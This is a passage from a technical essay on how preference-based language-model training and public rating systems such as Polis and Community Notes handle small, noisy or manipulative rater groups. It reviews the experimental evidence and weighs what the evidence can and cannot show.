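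Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. The argument for worst-group training therefore depends on cases where groups differ in data or difficulty, which are also the cases where a developer most needs to know why a group is doing badly.

### Shrinking the minority

*SharedRep-RLHF* contains the most direct test of tiny groups. It repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with minority shares from 20% down to 1%. As the share fell, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority increasingly poorly compared with a policy trained on the minority's true rewards. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share was about 20%. The original experiment used a 20% share, so its result might have been less encouraging with a smaller minority.

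The paper then compared MaxMin-RLHF with its own method, which fits part of the reward model to data from all groups. In a new film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the other task, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved grade-school maths problems. The majority gave 80% weight to brevity and 20% to correctness, while the minority gave 80% to whether the solution asked guiding questions and 20% to correctness. Scoring functions supplied all the labels, so even the smallest group's labels were perfectly consistent.

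The table gives the minority's average score on each task. The film-review experiment had no 15% setting.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

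A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. That policy had the same objective and differed only in having correct rewards, so the shortfall comes mainly from errors in the reward models. With a 5% minority on the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF got only about a third of the true-reward policy's score. Its answers scored higher for the minority than the true-reward policy's on 5% of prompts, compared with 25% for SharedRep-RLHF.

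A tiny group can therefore be selected as the worst off and still be served badly. The maximin rule only determines which group's reward model is used to train the policy. If that reward model estimates the group's preferences poorly, further training raises the policy's score without helping the group much. This kind of capture is particularly wasteful because the majority gives up some of what it wants while the minority hardly benefits.

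Readers can't tell from the scores how often the minority had the lowest estimated reward and so determined the training objective. Some of the shortfall may have come from the opposite error, in which the minority's reward was overestimated and training optimized for another group instead. A developer would need to track the group weights to distinguish these cases, and would need a better measure than the group's own reward model to tell whether the weighting helped.

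On the maths task with minority shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the true-reward policy's on 31% and 32% of prompts, compared with 25% and 23% for SharedRep-RLHF. The paper's discussion describes its own method, SharedRep-RLHF, as better on this measure, but that is true only for minority shares up to 10%. The reversal is plausible because sharing restricts the minority's reward to a mixture of traits learned mostly from other people, which helps when the minority has little data of its own but may hurt once it has enough.

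However, the maths results are too irregular to support a precise threshold. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and its score jumped from 0.19 to 0.32 between 10% and 15%. The margins of error on this task are all 0.004 or less, so they probably reflect variation between test prompts rather than training runs. If repeated runs vary by much more, some of the reversal could be luck. The film-review results are more convincing, since the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF rises steadily with its share, and the shared method is ahead at every share tested.

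A developer shouldn't adopt 20% as a minimum group size, because a reward model's accuracy depends mainly on the number of comparisons rather than the group's share of the pool. Training on real raters would also take more comparisons than training on a scoring function. When a group's preferences are close to even, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the measured difference to 60% of its true size. Getting the same relative precision then takes about 2.8 times as many labels ($1/0.6^2$).

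### Weights that track each group's recent score

By 2026, researchers were looking for a training objective between the average group reward and the minimum. Srewa and colleagues proposed APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment) for federated training. In their design, each group sends the server only the rewards it assigns to the model's answers.

After each round, APPA updates a running record $h_g$ of how well the model has served group $g$:

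$$h_g \;\leftarrow\; 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g$$

Here $\bar r_g$ is the group's average reward in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups with a poor record get larger weights in the next round:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

For each answer, the server combines the groups' rewards into $\ln\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $N$ is the number of groups. This resembles the soft minimum of Park and colleagues, but the exponents are positive, so the preference for badly served groups comes entirely from the weights $\alpha_g$. The server switches to a plain average when the rewards are nearly equal, as measured by an index of how much they vary relative to their average.

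Srewa and colleagues tested this on two sets of opinion surveys with three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. One set was the international collection that Ramesh and colleagues used, with countries as groups. The other covered demographic groups in the United States, such as Protestants, Republicans and people earning over $100,000. In one task, the model predicted what share of a group would choose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. It gave a single response for all groups. The targets came from a separate model that predicted each group's answers, because many groups hadn't answered every question.

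All three ways of combining rewards started from a model fine-tuned on the most common answer to each question. The table gives the ranking score of the worst-off group.

| Groups and model | Before reinforcement learning | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
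| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The headline result, an improvement of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-off group, matches the first row. Part of that improvement reflects how badly averaging did in that case. Gemma scored 0.434 before fine-tuning, so APPA improved on the original model by about 6%, while averaging left the worst-off country with a lower score than before.

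Across both tasks, APPA had the best worst-group score in all six tests on countries. Its results on the US groups were mixed. In the ranking task, minimum aggregation had a better worst-group score than APPA with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, none of the three methods matched the worst-group score of the model before reinforcement learning. When Qwen predicted shares for the US groups, minimum aggregation had a higher average score across groups than APPA, 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. Many of the differences on the US groups are under 0.01, and the results include no measure of variation between runs, so which method came first is weak evidence of which is better.

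The share-prediction results also suggest that optimizing the minimum isn't always the best way to raise it. With Gemma on the country data, the worst-off country scored 0.808 under minimum aggregation, 0.812 under averaging and 0.843 under APPA. This may be because minimum aggregation discards the other groups' rewards, even when they would have guided the model towards answers that suited everyone.

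These experiments didn't add noise to any group, but the weight formula shows what would happen. Suppose three groups reach a reward of 0.85 and a fourth stays at 0.60 because no answer matches its erratic labels. Once the records settle, the fourth group's weight is

$$\frac{e^{0.40/0.1}}{e^{0.40/0.1} + 3\,e^{0.15/0.1}} \approx 0.80$$

and it stays there for as long as the score stays low. APPA is milder than the update used by Ramesh and colleagues, under which a lasting gap pushes the weight ever closer to one. But it has no way of recognising that the extra weight isn't helping. The running record smooths out brief bad luck, since a single bad round has lost about 90% of its effect after ten more, but a permanently low score doesn't fade.

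The switch to a plain average gives some protection. If the three clean groups score 0.85 on every question and the fourth scores less than about 0.19 below them, the index is high enough for the server to use equal weights. If the gap is slightly larger, the fourth group's weight jumps from 25% to nearly 70%. In practice, rewards vary from question to question, which lowers the index. In the ranking task, the index ended between 0.70 and 0.89 under APPA, well below the 0.99 needed for the switch.

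Whether a divided group scores low also depends on the task. When the task is to predict the share of the group that chooses each answer, a model can score perfectly on a 60 to 40 split by predicting 60 to 40, so sincere disagreement needn't lower the group's score. Scoring predicted shares therefore has much the same effect as subtracting a noise floor. In the ranking task, a nearly even split can put either answer first. If there are two answers and the target order is random, the group averages 0.5 whatever the model does. Small groups may be most affected, because the target predictions rely on a few examples drawn from each group's own data, and a small group has fewer to draw on.

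### Buying labels for poorly represented people

A developer can also respond to a badly represented group by collecting better data from it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget of human labels among people. A language model predicts every person's choice in every comparison. The developer then pays for human labels on some comparisons and keeps the predictions for the rest.

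Their method buys the labels that seem likely to do the most good. Let $\hat p$ be the base model's predicted chance that a person prefers a given response, and $\hat\mu$ the average prediction of several other models. The expected squared error of the base model's prediction is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^{\,2}$$

A person's representation score $U$ is one minus the average expected error across that person's comparisons, and a purchased label counts as having no error. The value of buying a label is then roughly proportional to

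$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

The developer can set a higher $w$ for people who matter more to the application. Setting $\rho$ below 1 prioritizes people whose preferences the data currently represent poorly. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

The main tests used four collections of invented people who each had a written profile and synthetic preferences. No human raters labelled the comparisons, so a "human label" was the answer already stored in the dataset, which the researchers treated as the truth. They revealed these labels for 20% of the comparisons, with double weight for a random tenth of the people and $\rho$ set to −5. They then used ordinary direct preference optimisation to train a four-billion-parameter model on the mixture of revealed and predicted labels.

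The baseline model was trained entirely on predicted labels, and the reference model entirely on true labels. By buying 20% of the labels, the new method recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between the two in how well they predicted people's preferences. The best competing method recovered 50% to 59%, and one that bought labels where the base model was least certain recovered 40% to 49%. For the worst-represented tenth of people, the new method recovered 72% to 105%. Recovery can exceed 100% because the reference model's performance is not an upper limit. These ranges include people whose labels the method could not buy.

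The differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the new method beat its closest competitor by 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and by 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-represented tenth. Results were encouraging in a small test where thirteen people ranked four models' answers by how well they suited 96 combinations of a profile and a prompt. The new method's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for choosing at random which labels to collect and 2.31 for full labelling, though full labelling ranked first more often.

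Most of the benefit seems to come from finding predictions that are likely to be wrong, not from favouring badly represented people. With equal weights for everyone, changing $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised label quality for the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues trained models under four priority settings, the choice of setting changed each measure by at most 0.13 points. The formula helps explain why these effects are small. Before any purchases, the average person scored about 0.82 and the worst-represented tenth about 0.77, so even $\rho=-5$ gives that tenth only about 1.3 times the average person's priority.

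Noise could still distort how labels are allocated. If all the models give 50-50 odds on a person's choice, the expected error is 0.25, but if they all give 90-10 odds, it is 0.09. Unpredictable people therefore get nearly three times the priority. Some of them have unusual tastes that labels would reveal, but others are nearly indifferent, and labels would help them little.

However, an unpredictable person can't keep taking up the label budget the way a noisy group can keep taking up training weight. Each purchase removes a comparison from the list and raises the person's score, which lowers the priority of the next purchase. But the score rises even if the label is wrong, so a rater who reverses a fifth of the labels would appear perfectly represented once the developer had bought all of them. Paying to repeat some questions would help catch this, but would leave less of the budget for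 new comparisons.

Ding and colleagues didn't use a worst-group objective, so they didn't test whether better data would prevent capture. Better data and a worst-group objective could work well together. *SharedRep-RLHF* found that maximin training fails a tiny minority largely because the minority's reward model is poor, and buying labels for that group would address the cause directly.

### How to test noise directly

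None of the main experiments in these five studies reversed one group's labels while leaving the others clean, or had one group label dishonestly. The best evidence on unequal noise still comes from work on classifiers. The maths task from *SharedRep-RLHF* would suit such a test, because its scoring functions would still give each group's true preferences after the researchers corrupted the training labels.

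Reversing 20% of the majority's labels would be especially informative. If the minority's true score then fell even though its own labels hadn't changed, the minority's small size couldn't be the explanation. The researchers would also have to train a model on the average objective with the same reversed labels, since noise can harm a minority under any objective that uses the noisy group's data. Only the additional harm under maximin would count as capture. Each setting would need several training runs because the existing maths results are so irregular.

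An experiment could test dishonest labelling by having one group answer truthfully except on pairs where the groups disagree. On those pairs, the group would flatten or exaggerate its preferences, whichever the objective rewards. Comparing the group's true score under dishonest labels with its true score under honest ones would show whether lying helps the group in a trained language model as it does in the formulas.

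## Evidence from real rater pools and public rating systems

In datasets that record who gave each label, some groups of raters are small. Researchers can simulate as many labels as they like for every group, but recruiting real people is harder.

### Small groups in large datasets

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. DICES has 60 to 70 per conversation in its larger part (990 conversations) and 123 in its smaller part (350 conversations). The raters judged single conversations instead of comparing two responses, but a developer collecting comparisons would face the same problem of group size.

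The larger part had 173 raters, 11 of whom were Black. An average rater judged about 417 conversations, so these 11 people would have supplied nearly 4,600 ratings, far more than the earlier threshold of 384. But at the correlation of 0.1 used earlier between one person's answers, these ratings are only as informative as about 108 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of 9 points. More ratings from the same 11 people could never be worth more than 110 independent ones, so the developer would have to recruit more Black raters to reach 384.

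Each conversation would have about four ratings from Black raters. If Black raters were evenly split on whether a conversation was safe, all four ratings would still agree one time in eight. If each conversation had only three to five raters drawn at random from this pool, between 72% and 82% of conversations would have no Black rater.

Covering many countries spreads raters even more thinly. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of human feedback on 21 language models, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. They held 8,011 conversations, about five each. A developer who treated each country as a group would have many groups like group D.

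Careless raters may also be more common in some groups than in others. In the smaller part of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The table compares their rater counts before and after the removals.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 23 |
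| Latino | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| White | 30 | 5 | 25 |

They also removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women. With groups this small, the racial differences could easily be due to chance. The cause hardly matters for capture, because a developer who skipped this check would have trained on one group with no flagged raters and another with a fifth of its raters flagged.

It is also hard to say which group is the noisiest. Latino raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, a measure of agreement that typically discounts the agreement expected by chance. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least on two simpler measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. A group that calls nearly everything safe would score high on the simpler measures even if its members never agreed about which conversations were unsafe.

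### Telling noise from disagreement

Low agreement among raters could mean carelessness or a real difference of opinion. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of each in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. For 42.6% of the test set posts with disagreement, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

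The crowdworkers had also marked the words that justified their labels. When two of them chose different labels in these disputes, their marked words overlapped substantially 73% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the raters had read the same content but placed the boundary between labels differently. This is good evidence against inattentive reading, but raters who misunderstood the definitions might mark the same words too. Mistakes would also tend to fall between neighbouring categories, so the concentration of disputes between "hateful" and "offensive" doesn't show whether the raters really disagreed or made mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate real differences from noise with three annotators per post, because one of the three may have misread it.

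The careless raters and the sincere 80-20 split compared earlier produce the same rate of disagreement. With two labels, three raters are unanimous on $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 52\%$ of posts in both cases and split on the other 48%. A hundred raters per post would measure the 80-20 division precisely, but wouldn't show whether carelessness or sincere disagreement caused it.

Recording who gave each label helps distinguish minority views from random errors, because people who share a view tend to dissent together on related questions, while errors are scattered. Halpern and colleagues point out that without rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of views fit the same preference shares. For example, if two questions each divide people evenly, there may be two camps that disagree on both, or four equal camps, one for each combination of answers.

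Asking the same rater the same question twice is a more direct test. A rater with a firm view gives the same answer both times, while one who errs at random 20% of the time does so on only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of repeats. If $r$ is the share of repeated answers that match, the flip rate is

$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

Measuring $r$ to within five points takes about 330 repeated questions, but Group D has only 25 comparisons to repeat. If 17 of the 25 answers matched, D's flip rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 50%.

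Repeating questions also misses some errors, because raters may remember their first answer, and someone who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake twice. A rater who is nearly indifferent between the options will look careless, even though their inconsistent answers are sincere.

Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, catch automated accounts and people who aren't reading, but miss raters who answer easy questions correctly and guess on hard ones. They can also remove dissenters if the "obvious" answer is contested. In the smaller part of DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert saw a problem and the majority didn't, which looks more like a different threshold than random error. A developer who used the expert's labels as an answer key would have marked a typical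 rater wrong on about a third of the questions.

### Polis and the effect of a few votes

Some public systems face similar problems without training a model, because they promote statements that several groups support. In Polis, an open-source tool for large online consultations, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts participants into a few opinion groups by how they vote, then scores each statement by what Polis calls group-informed consensus:

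$$C = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{S_g + 2}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement and $S_g$ is the number who voted on it. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator is equivalent to giving each group two extra votes, one for and one against, which shrinks the group's agreement rate towards one half. Without these extra votes, the score would be zero if a group's only vote was against the statement.

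Suppose three large groups have each cast 100 votes on a statement, with 80 in favour in each group. Their combined score is 0.50. The table shows how adding a small fourth group changes that score.

| Fourth group's votes | Its factor | Statement's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 for | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 against | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 against | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 25 against | 0.04 | 0.02 |

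Two votes can change which statement ranks higher. A rival statement with 60% support in the large groups and two votes in favour from the small group scores 0.16. If the same two people opposed the more popular statement, the rival ranks above it.

The smoothing also penalises statements that few members of a small group have seen. If 80% of the group would agree with a statement but only two members have voted on it, the group's factor averages 0.65 instead of 0.79. Shrinking the estimate towards the other groups' level of support, as in the earlier win-rate example, would avoid this penalty.

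Multiplying the factors ranks statements in the same order as their geometric mean, so a large enough block of opponents can push a statement's score arbitrarily close to zero. Because the software forms groups from the votes, it might also put accounts that vote alike into their own group. That group's factor would then count as much as the factor of a group with thousands of members.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

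Blocking has more visible consequences on Community Notes, the social network X's fact-checking program. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

The algorithm doesn't divide contributors into groups. It predicts the rating that contributor $u$ gives to note $n$, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

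$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the contributor's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term is positive when the contributor's viewpoint $f_u$ matches the note's slant $f_n$. The fitting procedure penalises the helpfulness and leniency terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. A note therefore gets a high $i_n$ mainly by winning over people who usually disagree. The basic rule publishes notes with $i_n$ above 0.4 and $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

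X also requires a minimum number of ratings from each contributor. A contributor's ratings can count only after they have made at least 10, and the system filters out contributors with very low helpfulness scores, according to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*. Other platforms have copied the approach. Meta, for example, first built its own version on X's published algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

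### How few raters can block a note

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings. Each main dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as in X's data. Because the researchers had set every note's true helpfulness and slant, they could count the helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish. Even with only honest raters and no polarisation, it missed roughly 30% to 40% of the helpful notes.

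They then added "bad" raters, who reversed their ratings of helpful notes and rated all other notes honestly. When these raters attacked every helpful note, they could block all the helpful notes by making up about 12% of the pool. Coordinated bad raters who attacked only notes with one slant had to make up about 20% of the pool to block all their targets, and they left other notes almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant, bad raters making up as little as 5% of the pool could block 90% of the targeted notes.

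The filter against bad raters removes anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked while bad raters were fairly rare. In the indiscriminate attack, once they made up about 12% of the pool, they had changed so many verdicts that their own ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

The collapse is probably sudden because helpful notes have similar average ratings. Honest raters in the simulation mark most of them "helpful" whether they are good or excellent. If 10% of raters switch from 1 to 0, each of these averages falls by about 0.1, and many notes may drop below the publication threshold together.

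These percentages may overstate how hard an attack is. Truong and colleagues chose the bad raters at random, so those raters spread their effort over the whole system. The study's data from X included about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of that is nearly 58,000 people. But the average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 5% to 20% of those is about 5 to 18. A campaign targeting only a few notes could concentrate its accounts on them. However, the simulated attackers knew exactly which notes deserved publication, whereas real attackers would have to guess.

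Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a real campaign of about that size. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to protect posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Across 84 posts, visible notes disappeared more often than usual. This suggests the campaign had an effect, but posts by party leaders attract many other partisan raters, who may have caused some of the disappearances. Indicator could not establish who was behind the five accounts, and X did not answer its request for comment.

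*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that, in data up to July 2024, 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that X had displayed later lost their status and disappeared. Raters whose past ratings tended to oppose those of a note's author supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after the note appeared. When the researchers reran the algorithm without these raters, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

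Chuai and colleagues take this as a sign that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. The rerun is also limited as evidence, because removing a note's most likely critics would tend to raise its score even if they were right. The algorithm is designed to require agreement from these same critics.

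Even without a conspiracy, ordinary partisan disagreement can be enough to veto a fact that one side has a strong motive to reject. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes a false claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The candidate had gained 21,870 votes in that round. More than 50 notes corrected the claim, but none reached consensus, and a shortage of ratings wasn't the problem.

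X does not appear to have published a reply to the simulation. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for sudden drops in publication, because the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% under attack. To do this, X would need a reliable way to identify targeted notes, and the algorithm's estimates of slant can be inaccurate. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticizes the existing model for giving all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. It proposes a quality-sensitive version intended to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation.

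### Where the comparison with training ends

Five hostile accounts may be able to block a note, but they can't get their own note published without support from people who usually disagree with them. Blocking a note leaves the post as it was. The closest parallel in training is the group with random labels, which keeps a model at its reference policy under the gain rule, whereas other forms of capture change the model.

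Contributors to Community Notes can also see the result and come back to change it, often for political reasons. Paid raters usually label a fixed set of responses, and they may never learn how the developer combines their labels. They are therefore probably less likely to manipulate the result, though they may be more careless. A developer who trains on feedback from a product's users is in a position closer to X's.

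False labels also affect the two systems differently. A rating on Community Notes mainly affects one note, whereas a reward model generalises from each comparison to responses nobody has rated. A few false labels could therefore influence many answers, or the honest labels around them could cancel them out. This is why the simulation's percentages don't carry over to training.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a deployed language model with a worst-group objective. Companies disclose little about how they combine raters' labels, so some may have done it without saying so.
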